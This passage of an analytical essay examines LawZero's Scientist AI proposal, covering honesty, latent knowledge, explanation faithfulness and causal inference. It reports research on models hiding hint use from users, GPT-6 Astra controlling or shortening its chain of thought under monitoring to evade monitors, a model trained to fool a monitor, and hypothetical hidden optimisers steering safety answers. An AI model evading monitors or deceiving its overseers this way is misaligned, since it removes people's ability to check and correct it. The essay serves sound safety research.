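The two standards can conflict. Suppose the posterior probability of an epidemic is 30%, but the network's internal estimate is 45% because it hasn't had enough computing power. If it reports 45%, it is honest in the ordinary sense but far from the posterior. If it reports 30%, it matches the posterior but does not report its own estimate. Reporting 30% would worry anyone who wants to know what the network represents internally, even though it gives the ministry the better number.

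The posterior standard has a practical advantage because a network's belief is hard to define precisely, whereas the posterior is a definite number whenever the question assumes nothing impossible. But developers could compare the network's answers with the posterior only on small problems or indirectly.

Bengio and colleagues focus on false confidence, and call a predictor epistemically cautious if it is rarely confident when the posterior is uncertain. With their threshold set at 0.1, for example, it fails on a question if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They show that the share of such failures shrinks towards zero with more training. However, the proof assumes that the network's answers approach the posterior on the questions people will ask, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. The result also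 allows confident mistakes on rare questions, which may include the ones that matter most.

In his talk, Bengio said he hopes for an AI that might withhold information but would not lie. A confident "true" or "false" could be trusted, while "unknown" might mean either that the model had no answer or that it had one but failed to report it. He concedes that this does not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge, but he thinks it is enough for a guardrail, which can block any action the model does not confidently classify as safe, though it would also block many harmless ones.

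Most questions about harm cannot be answered with certainty in advance, so Bengio proposes asking about the probability itself. "An epidemic will occur" is uncertain, but "the posterior probability of an epidemic is between 0.90 and 0.95" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false. This lets the argument apply to forecasts. However, the network must then learn facts about a quantity that nobody can calculate at full scale, so the argument again depends on how well the training generalises.

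### Whether facts explain testimony

The proposal depends on facts explaining what people say better than other statements do. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. People's beliefs usually come from the world, so facts are causes of what they say. A single fact can explain what many people say in different languages and settings. Facts also have to be consistent with each other, whereas it can be true both that one person made a claim and that another denied it. Still, Bengio and colleagues present the proposal's assumption about facts as something to test.

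Shared errors are the difficult case. Imagine that the odds that an infection spreads among children are even, and ten doctors then say it does not. Each doctor is three times as likely to say this if it is true than if it is false. If the doctors reached their views separately, their statements multiply the odds that they are right by 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, which makes the claim almost certain. If they all simply repeat one textbook, and the textbook is three times as likely to contain the claim if it is true, the odds only triple, and the probability rises to 75%.

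When many people make the same claim, a good model therefore needs to consider both "it is true" and "they all read the same textbook" as explanations. Bengio and colleagues allow for both. But the model has to discover the common source, which can be difficult because a mistake that everyone repeats can look very much like a fact.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested something close to this by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one condition the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and every error his program could have generated. A model that only copied the frequencies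 in its training data would score exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, the largest of the four models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%, while the smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, none of the models preferred the correct solutions, whose shares ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shares below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, and the shares came closer to 50% when he compared solutions of equal length.

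He also trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Their correct share fell from 55% to 43% when they could learn which false answer each problem would have. However, the 86-million-parameter model still favored correct answers under one consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. Its correct share was 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

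A common explanation for such preferences is that truth compresses better, because a model can store one correct rule in less space than many unrelated errors. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they argue that facts provide compact explanations. Krestnikov designed two experiments to find this mechanism, but neither supported it. He now treats compression as a motivation for the work, not as something he has measured.

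These results do not refute Bengio and colleagues' assumption, because Krestnikov's models learned to continue text without records of who said what, separate measurements or variables for whether a claim was true. Under contextualisation, a false rule of arithmetic would conflict with every recorded computation it got wrong. But his experiments suggest that if many people repeat a consistent falsehood, prediction alone may not remove it. The assumption is therefore most convincing for claims whose consequences someone has measured or computed, and least convincing for claims where there is only testimony.

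### Whether factual wording keeps its meaning

The proposal also requires plain factual statements to mean the same thing in every subject. Measurements, computations and proofs would supply many direct examples of such statements in physics or mathematics, but very few about what a politician intended. If the predictor learns the factual form mainly from laboratory results, it is not obvious how it will interpret "the minister meant to mislead parliament".

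Bengio and colleagues reply that the required "x is true" variable gives the predictor practice in every subject where people make claims. They also expect each statement's relations to other statements to keep its meaning stable. A paraphrase or translation should get the same probability, and a contradiction should get the opposite one. They describe these as reasons for a premise that developers would have to test. When someone asked Bengio after his talk which part of the programme might be hardest, he picked this one and said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the latent variables would drift.

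He suggested checking the variables against the way an ordinary language model uses the same words. This would catch a variable whose meaning had drifted into something strange, but it might miss one that had come to mean "informed people say x", because ordinary models learned their usage from what people say. Such a variable would also pass many tests of paraphrase and translation. A better test would use claims on which most testimony is wrong but indirect evidence points to the truth.

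Political claims show how hard it can be to work out what is true from what people say. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. According to a summary by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models relying on built-in knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every rating, from true to false, counts equally. Models with advanced reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average, and web search helped inconsistently.

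These scores may make the models look worse than they are, since a model can identify a claim as misleading and still choose the wrong grade. They also measure accuracy, not calibration, which researchers could test only by collecting each model's probabilities. But DeVerna and colleagues' results suggest that developers can't assume a model will estimate the truth well in a subject just because it was trained on a lot of text about it.

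### Training on labelled claims

Contextualisation appears to have no published experimental test. None of the three works listed on LawZero's *Research* page involves training a model on contextualised data. The closest experiments test whether ordinary language models learn from labels attached to claims.

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports discouraging results from training models further on documents that make a false claim and warn repeatedly that it is false. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. After this training, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model, answered as if such claims were true 88.6% of the time on average, up from 2.5%. When the documents had no warnings, the rate was 92.4%, so the warnings made almost no difference in training. Yet models recognised the claims as false when given the same documents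 in a prompt, so they could evidently understand the warnings.

The effect also persisted when the documents were labeled as fiction or as coming from a debunked conspiracy website, according to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the experiments. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, reduced the average rate to 39.9%.

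A communication-act record is also a claim with a label attached, so LawZero's model might similarly learn the Flat Earth Society's claim without the label attributing it to the society. But the training methods differ in important ways. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary text training, which rewards a model for predicting the words of a claim regardless of the warning attached to it. Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor on whole statements and make it estimate separately whether the claim is true. They also would not start from an existing language model, though they say experiments that did could provide useful evidence.

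Training a model from the beginning may also matter. In a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a reader asked about novels. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction, and if they ignored every sign that it was fiction, they should treat many invented events as real. An effect that is strong when a finished model is trained further on a batch of similar documents might be much weaker when a new model is trained on the same claim alongside the rest of its data.

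Another experiment had more success with labels. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever appeared inside a marked block of the prompt, using about 200 to 500 invented documents for each fact. The trained models believed the marked facts more than the original model did when given them in a prompt, but they often abandoned those beliefs when someone argued with them over several turns. Models that had each learned one false fact from 10,000 documents, with no marked block, were harder to argue out of it. So training can teach a model to treat a mark as a sign of truth, at least to some extent. Contextualisation also requires the model to learn not to treat a claim as true merely because someone made it.

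### Comparing internal states with statements

Researchers can also look inside a network for signs that it represents a statement as false while asserting it. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true from false statements using the network's internal activity. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used probes and behavioural tests to find out how deeply models believed 24 false facts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the facts by prompting it, editing the parts of the network associated with each fact, or training it on 40,000 invented documents per fact mixed with ordinary web text.

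When a prompt gave the model a false fact, its statements did not match its internal states. The model used the fact in related tasks. For example, after a prompt told it that cakes bake at 450°F, it used that temperature when writing software for an oven. But it often gave the fact up when challenged, and its internal activity differed from its activity for facts it actually knew. Training on documents usually removed this mismatch. The model then defended the false fact, and the probes found that its representation of the fact resembled that of a true one. The exceptions were claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

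A probe could therefore help the ministry catch a model asserting something it internally represents as false. It would not help much if the training documents had misled the model, because the statement and the internal state would then match. Contextualisation is meant to address this second problem by changing how the model learns from documents.

Probes can also confuse truth with what people would say. "Krasnodar is in Russia" is true, but it is also a likely sentence, so a probe might learn to detect likely sentences instead of true ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data that separate these properties. Some examples are negated statements, so that "Krasnodar is not in South Africa" counts as honest and "Krasnodar is not in Russia" as deceptive. Others are questions about chemical symbols with an instruction to give the opposite of the right answer, so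 that the probe can't succeed by detecting obedience instead of truth. Researchers can build these examples because they know the answers. For questions that nobody can check, they have to hope that the probe still detects the same property, which is the difficulty Christiano and colleagues described.

Some evidence suggests that models can report directly on their own internal states. In a paper on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a network's activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This ability is narrow, and the experimenters knew the right answer because they had caused the disturbance. Asking a model what it believes about the world is harder, because its behaviour may not be consistent with a single belief. The model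 that Slocum and colleagues trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

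## Explanations that show why the model gives its answer

Suppose the ministry uses its predictor to estimate the probability that an existing drug shortens the new infection. The estimate is 72%, and an official asks why. She may want to know how the drug would work, what evidence supports the figure, or how the network computed it. People call all three answers explanations, but a good answer to one question can be useless or misleading as an answer to another.

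A causal account describes causes and effects in the world, for instance that the drug blocks an enzyme the virus needs. The grounds for an estimate are the evidence and assumptions that support it, such as two hospitals' reports of faster recoveries. A computational description traces how the network's internal activity turned the question into a number.

The grounds for believing something can be its effects rather than its causes. If the drug works, its effect helps cause the hospitals' reports, and those reports are grounds for believing that it works. Officials can also have good grounds for trusting a drug whose mechanism nobody understands.

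The enzyme story could be true but unfaithful if the network gave 72% because of the drug's name. Even an accurate description of the network's computation might not help her. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains an "explainer" model to answer questions about a target model's internal activity, such as which inputs activate a particular direction in one layer. Accurate answers would help an engineer look for a hidden shortcut, but they would not tell an official whether the two hospitals are reliable.

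A faithful explanation can cite bad evidence. If one hospital invented its results, the predictor may still have relied on them exactly as the explanation states.

### How the Explainer works

LawZero's design mainly offers grounds for its answers, though some of the statements it cites may describe causes. The predictor can either return a probability directly from one pass through the network, which Bengio and colleagues compare to quick human intuition, or work through explicit statements that the Explainer proposes.

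In the slower method, the Explainer takes the question and proposes a small set of latent statements that may matter. It can also propose a structure for them, such as a chain in which each statement depends on the one before. The predictor then estimates the probability of each statement, randomly sets it to true or false according to that probability, and estimates the answer given those values. The system repeats this many times and averages the results. Averaging over everything that might be relevant would be infeasible, so the Explainer selects the few statements worth considering. Bengio and colleagues stress that the Explainer saves computation and is not an independent source of truth.

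They give the example of a proof sketch. A network might only be able to estimate roughly whether a mathematical conjecture follows from some axioms. If the Explainer proposes a good sketch and the predictor assigns each step a high probability, the sketch justifies much more confidence in the answer, and the system can show it to the user.

Unlike a language model that writes an explanation after answering, this system calculates its answer from the explanation. If the predictor assigned a different probability to one of the statements, the average would change as well. This holds only for the slower method. If the system gives its quick answer and then displays some statements beside it, the answer was not calculated from those statements.

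### Two reports that may share a source

The drug question shows what such a breakdown can add. Before any reports arrive, the predictor gives the drug a 0.3 chance of working. A hospital will report faster recoveries with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not. Two hospitals then report faster recoveries.

If they studied separate patients and reached their conclusions independently, both reports count:

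0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192 (the drug works, and both hospitals report it)

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.028 (the drug does not work, and both hospitals report that it does)

0.192 / (0.192 + 0.028) = 0.87

If the second hospital merely repeated what the first one said, its report adds nothing:

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63

Now suppose that copying and independence were equally likely beforehand. Two favourable reports had a 0.38 chance of appearing if one hospital copied the other, and a 0.22 chance if the hospitals worked separately. Seeing both reports therefore raises the probability of copying from 0.50 to 0.38/0.60, or 0.63, which happens to be close to the drug's probability in the copying case. Taking the midpoint of 0.87 and 0.63, which is 0.75, would be a mistake because it still treats copying and independence as equally likely.

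| Where the reports came from | Probability of this | Probability that the drug works if so | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital copied the other | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| The hospitals worked separately | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.72 |

The Explainer proposes the statement "both reports have the same source", and the predictor supplies all the numbers. If the system drew a value for that statement 25 times and averaged the answers, the result would typically be about two percentage points from 0.72.

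An official who sees only 0.72 cannot tell whether it is worth finding out more. The table shows her that one telephone call to the second hospital would move the figure to 0.63 or 0.87. If the ministry buys drugs only when they have at least an 80% chance of working, she should make the call, because there is a 37% chance that it will justify a purchase. If the ministry's threshold is 60%, the call can't change the decision, so she can skip it.

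The breakdown also lets her add what she knows. If she remembers that the same research team runs both hospitals' trials, she can't tell from the 0.72 alone whether the predictor already accounted for this. The table shows that the predictor treated a shared source as likely but not certain, so she can use the figure for a shared source, 0.63, instead. She can also see that a third report from that team would add very little evidence.

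### Whether training penalises an empty rationale

Bengio and colleagues claim that if a rationale looks plausible but does not support its conclusion, the probabilities of its statements must be inconsistent with one another, and that training penalises this inconsistency. Their training objective reaches its minimum only when all the predictor's answers match the Bayesian posterior, whose probabilities are always consistent.

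This works for some bad rationales. Suppose the predictor outputs the probabilities in the table but gives 0.90 as its overall answer. A weighted average of 0.63 and 0.87 can't exceed 0.87, so at least one of the numbers is wrong, and training on these questions would make them more consistent.

But an irrelevant rationale can still be consistent. The Explainer could propose "the manufacturer has its headquarters in Basel". The predictor might give this a probability of 0.5 and answer 0.72 whether it is true or false. The average is then also 0.72, so the objective doesn't penalise the rationale. The claim is therefore too strong if "does not support" includes "has no bearing on". Users can easily see this failure if the system displays the answer for both cases, because the two answers are the same, but they can't see it if the system displays only the sentence about Basel and the final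 0.72.

A deeper limit is that every number in the breakdown is itself a quick answer from the network. The 0.63 for copying might rest on similar wording in the two reports, or on an irrelevant feature of the hospitals' names. The official can ask for an explanation of that number, and then of the explanation, but she will eventually reach estimates that the system cannot break down further. Bengio and colleagues accepted this in their 2025 proposal. They compared the predictor to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but relies in daily life on fast intuitions that she may not be able to put into words. They expect that the intuitive answer to a particular question will often be more precise than the leading causal explanation, but will generally remain uninterpretable.

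In discussing how to elicit latent knowledge, the 2026 paper also admits that internal representations that never surface through the Explainer could contain beliefs that the system's statements cannot express. Bengio and colleagues say the remaining worry is a hidden optimiser in the network's weights that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that, to be dangerous, it would have to either show signs of agency in explanations that people can check or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors. Their separate safety argument is meant to show that such a pattern is improbable.

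Researchers can at least measure consistency without knowing the right answers. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current language models are already consistent, though none had received LawZero's training. He gave each model a short set of records, such as reports on a claim from sources with known track records. In separate conversations, he asked for the probability of the claim, the probability of a latent statement such as "this source is careful", and the probability of the claim if the latent statement were true or false. He then compared the model's direct answer about the claim with the average calculated from its other answers.

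The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own averages by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The least consistent, Claude Haiku 5.5, had a mean gap equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. All the models did well when the records stated every probability, as in the drug example. The gaps grew when the records used words such as "usually", and especially when the claim combined several linked parts. Rewording a question three ways showed that some gaps came from unstable answers, but Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had substantial inconsistencies under every wording. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

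Within every model, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors. This is partly inevitable, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be right, but it makes the gap a useful warning when nobody knows the truth. The gap does not show which answer is better. Where Gemini's two answers clearly disagreed, the one that averaged over the latent statement was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Averaging over explanations will not always improve a predictor, because its estimates for the latent statements may be worse than its direct estimate of the answer.

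A small gap does not prove that an explanation is faithful, either, because a model could happen to reach 0.72 by two unrelated routes.

### Experiments on written reasoning

Most of the evidence about faithful explanations comes from language models that write out a chain of thought before answering. Researchers often test these models by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint reports doing so. In a typical design, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) puts a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, always naming an option the model had not picked. It then examines only the cases in which the model switches to that option.

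*Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint experiments on reasoning models from several families. One AI judge, Sonnet, rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a pipeline that combined keyword patterns with another language model rated 82.6% as faithful. The ratings differed most, by 43 points, for hints that appealed to a person's opinion. Measured faithfulness therefore depends heavily on the method used. A firmer finding is that, across all the model families, models mentioned hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

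In the same experiments, the models acknowledged the hints far more often in their chains of thought than in the answers that users read. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These rates are approximate because they come from keyword matching, but the gap is far too large for matching errors to explain. An official who received only the final answers would almost never have learned about the hint.

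*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that mentioning the hint is a poor test of faithfulness. A model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. The paper's central argument is that a model can also leave the hint out and still reason faithfully. Perhaps the professor's opinion made the model look again at option B, and it then found a good reason to choose it. If the model would have dropped B without that reason, the answer depended partly on it, and an explanation that gives only that reason is incomplete but not made up. The experiments used fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

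This objection weakens the claim that models invent their reasons, but it doesn't help the ministry much, because an official would still want to know that a professor's opinion had started the process.

### Why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Incomplete reasoning can still help people spot misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, but warned that this advantage may be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance, because models that cannot control their reasoning at will cannot easily hide things from its readers.

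That reassurance lasted only until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write down incriminating information. In a test with more than 13,000 tasks, which Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes, researchers told models to alter their reasoning in particular ways. For chains of roughly a thousand tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When Astra learned that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

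These results mainly show what Astra can do when told to, because OpenAI obtained them largely by instructing the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra violated security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But the trend seems to be continuing. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

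OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could do more reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

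### What carries over to a different kind of training

Some of these findings depend on how developers train today's models. The Scientist AI would receive no rewards for completing tasks or pleasing users, so it would lack one cause of greater control over written reasoning. It would also return probabilities for statements instead of following instructions, so users could not directly order it to disguise its reasoning. The other cause, model-generated data, may partly remain, because Bengio and colleagues planned in 2025 to train the predictor on large amounts of synthetic data from its own world-model. Such data would differ from chains of thought written by another language model, and nobody seems to have tested whether it has a similar effect.

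The finding about unwritten reasoning applies more directly. A better predictor will usually give better quick answers, which come without visible reasons. If the Scientist AI predicts well, users may have less and less reason to wait for the slower method, and more of the reasoning will go into the numbers inside each breakdown, where users can't see it. A network's architecture also affects how much reasoning is hidden, whatever the training objective. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of the network repeatedly and so allow more computation before anything is written. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. A predictor built on such a network could have the same problem.

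Researchers could adapt the hint experiments by adding a professor's opinion to a question and checking whether the Explainer cites it whenever the answer changes. The opinion should affect an honest predictor's answer because it is legitimate evidence, recorded as a communication act. If the opinion instead led the predictor to raise its probability for some other statement, the breakdown would look complete but omit the opinion that changed the answer.

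There is also some evidence that training can improve explanations. Developers normally avoid grading chains of thought because it might teach models to write reasoning that only looks acceptable. OpenAI once graded them by accident and concluded that the damage was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. LawZero intends to train its explanations deliberately, but would grade them by whether they help predict the data, not by how they look to a reader.

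*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes experiments that rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or human labels. The experiments used three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to fool a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three, and reasoning and output became more consistent across the experiments. This is encouraging for LawZero's idea of training explanations for consistency. However, a chain of thought that only stated the answer in advance would also be highly informative about it, so this kind of reward does not by itself ensure that a model gives its reasons.

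### Choosing among true statements

Even a faithful breakdown has to leave things out, and the omissions can mislead. Suppose the predictor supports its 72% by telling the official that two hospitals have independently published reports of faster recoveries, where "independently" means only that they published at different times. Or suppose it leaves out "independently" and tells her that two hospitals have reported faster recoveries. The second version is true, but if she treats the reports as separate evidence and does the calculation herself, she will get 87%, about fifteen points too high.

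The consistency checks would not catch this. A perfectly consistent predictor gives 0.72 whichever statements it averages over, so it could leave copying out of the breakdown without changing the total. The checks ensure that the figure is consistent, not that the explanation includes copying, and the official also uses the explanation to decide whether to make a telephone call.

The way a system selects its explanations therefore matters, even when every explanation is true. A system might show her one scenario at a time, each with the correct probability that the drug works in that scenario. If it draws scenarios according to their probability, about 63 in 100 will involve a shared source and 37 separate reports, and the average of the probabilities she sees will approach 72%. A system built to sell the drug would show her separate reports every time, leading her to estimate 87%. A system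 built to block the purchase would always show her the shared source, leading her to estimate 63%.

Sampling by probability can still mislead her by chance if she sees only one scenario, because there is a 37% chance that it will be the one with separate reports. Showing several scenarios, or printing each one's probability beside it, would fix this.

In LawZero's design, the Explainer can raise the question of whether the reports share a source, but the predictor samples whether they do, so the Explainer can't present only the favourable case. In the 2025 proposal, training would look for short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. If it rewarded whichever scenario made the answer more certain, it would favour separate reports, because 87% is closer to certainty than 63%, even though a shared source is more probable. Having the predictor sample the truth values avoids this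 bias.

The Explainer could still fail to raise the question, because Bengio and colleagues require it to consider whether each reported claim is true but not whether two reports have a common origin. Their definition of honesty covers the predictor's probabilities but not the choice of statements to display. The risk of a misleading choice would be especially high if developers later adjusted the Explainer using officials' ratings of how helpful its explanations were. People tend to find an explanation helpful when it convinces them, so the Explainer could learn to choose true statements for their persuasiveness, even if all the probabilities were honest.

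Developers could have ordinary code make the final selection instead of the Explainer. The code could use the predictor to calculate how much its answer would change, on average, if the official learned whether each candidate statement was true, and then list the statements from the largest average change to the smallest. The question about a shared source would change the answer by about 11 points, so it would come near the top, and the one about Basel would come last. The code could rank only the statements that someone had proposed, which is a good reason to let officials add their own, such as one about whether the manufacturer paid for either hospital's study.

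## Conditioning on an action and carrying it out

Officials can make the wrong decision even with an honest figure and a faithful explanation if the figure answers a different question from the one they face. "How many treated patients die?" is easy to confuse with "How many patients would die if we treated them?", but the answers can support opposite policies.

Suppose hospitals have records of 1,000 patients with the new infection, half of them severely ill. The treatment is scarce and doctors mostly save it for the worst cases, so severe patients make up 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated. (These figures, like the other ministry figures below, are illustrative.)

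| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Treated patients do better in both rows, but worse overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. If someone asks for P(death | treated), the predictor should answer 33%, which is honest and calibrated and gets the best expected Brier score. A hospital planning beds for its treated patients might want this kind of number. But a minister who took 33% and 18% as the results of treating and not treating would withdraw a treatment that saves lives.

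Her choice doesn't change how many patients arrive severely ill, so she needs to keep the death rates in each group and apply them to all the patients:

Treat everyone: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

Treat no one: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

### What the do-operator changes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the second kind of probability as P(death | do(treat)). The do-operator sets a variable from outside, which cuts the link between the variable and its usual causes but leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Under do(treat), doctors no longer choose patients by severity, but severity still affects who survives.

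With s standing for severe or mild, the two probabilities are:

P(death | treat) = sum over s of P(death | treat, s) × P(s | treat)

P(death | do(treat)) = sum over s of P(death | treat, s) × P(s)

Conditioning and intervening differ only in the weights they use. Conditioning uses the 80–20 split found among treated patients, because a patient's having received the treatment is evidence of how ill they were. Intervening uses the 50–50 split in the whole population.

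The second formula gives the right answer only under three conditions. Severity has to be the only thing that affects both treatment and survival. If richer patients get the treatment more often and also survive more often for other reasons, the calculation has to account for wealth too. Severity must also come before treatment. And the hospitals must have treated some patients at each level of severity and left others untreated, or there would be no death rate to put in the formula. The table shows that this last condition holds but contains no evidence about the other two.

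### Two stories that fit the same records

The same table could also describe a case in which doctors picked patients at random, the hospitals recorded severity a week later, and the treatment left 80% of patients severely ill, compared with 20% of those who went without it. Because the treatment would then do its harm partly by making patients severely ill, adjusting for severity would be a mistake, and 33% and 18% would be the actual results of treating and not treating.

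Treating 1,000 patients saves 75 lives in the first story and causes 150 extra deaths in the second. A million more records of the same kind would not help the ministry determine which story is true.

A causal effect is identifiable from observational data if the distribution of those data determines it. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) points out that two processes can be indistinguishable by observation, however much data there is. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) explains that even an arbitrarily expressive model cannot in general recover the effects of interventions from observations alone.

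Predicting the effect of an action takes good data as well as causal knowledge. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about language models, which researchers sometimes treat as a source of causal knowledge. A model might correctly treat severity as a cause of both treatment and survival, but wrongly estimate that only 10% of cases are severe. It would then predict that 8.5% of patients would die if everyone got the treatment, when the correct figure is 22.5%.

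A Bayesian predictor would average over the two stories in proportion to their prior probabilities, since both fit the records equally well. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) similarly proves that, in simple linear models, the posterior never settles on the true causal structure from observational data alone. If the prior gave the stories equal weight, the predictor would forecast 27.75% deaths with treatment and 24% without, and the minister would withhold treatment. If the prior gave the first story more than two-thirds of the weight, the predictor would forecast fewer deaths with treatment than without. Two honest predictors with the same records could therefore lead the minister to opposite decisions.

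### Whether a predictor has to act to learn causes

One objection to the Scientist AI starts from this limit. The system outputs conditional probabilities, which describe associations, and associations alone cannot show which causal model is correct. Reinforcement learning lets a system try an action and see what follows. According to the objection, a predictor that never acts cannot learn causes and will fall behind systems that explore.

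However, Bengio and colleagues put their prior over causal models, which they define as programs that give each variable an equation for computing it from its causes and random noise. To answer a question about do(treat), the system would in principle compute the answer under each model and average the results, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities. In every model, causes cannot come later than their effects, so hospital records showing that patients were severely ill before anyone treated them would rule out the second story.

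Bengio and colleagues also require training on questions written with the do-operator. The formal requirement covers only one kind of intervention, publishing one of the predictor's own answers, but they suggest generating practice statements from sampled pieces of causal models. This could teach the predictor what "do" means, but not which causal model is right, because the practice answers would be only as good as the models that generated them. They also acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include questions with the do-operator, though they sketch how to add them.

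So the reply answers the claim that the system handles only associations, but it doesn't settle which of the two stories is true. Settling that requires someone to intervene, or an event that happens to have the same effect, but the predictor doesn't have to be the one intervening. If a coin decides who gets the treatment, the first story implies that half the patients in each group will be severely ill, and the second implies 80% and 20%. A predictor that reads the results can learn as much from them as the people who tossed the coin. In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues also say they can turn probabilistic predictions into designs for experiments, which people could then carry out.

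Much experimental knowledge is already in print. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models learn causal expectations from scientific text because so much of it describes interventions, such as what happens to a set of coupled oscillators when someone holds one of them still. In LawZero's design, most such sentences would be records of what an author claimed, so the predictor would also have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

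Even good trials of two drugs given separately do not generally determine what happens to patients who take both, since the drugs might interact. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) states that the joint effect is not identifiable if two causal models agree on the observations and on every separate trial but disagree about the combination. Researchers then need another trial or an extra assumption about how the effects combine.

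A model may also fail to use experimental evidence it has learned from. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), language models learned the direction of cause and effect from experimental data in 41 of 50 cases. When observational correlations competed with that evidence, the models got 18 of 50 right and reversed the direction in 19. Removing the correlations from the context immediately restored the ability. Relying on correlations was a sensible shortcut in these experiments, because the correlations indicated the correct direction for most pairs of variables, but it is worrying for the ministry, whose questions will often come with pages of ordinary hospital statistics.

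The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke, partly by arguing that any hidden common cause would have to be implausibly powerful. Their conclusion depended on assumptions, but ones they could defend. For a drug with several good trials, the predictor's answer can rest mostly on data, provided the drug works on the new infection as it did on the old one. Bengio and colleagues explicitly require a general version of this condition, that every future variable must share its causal mechanism with some past variable.

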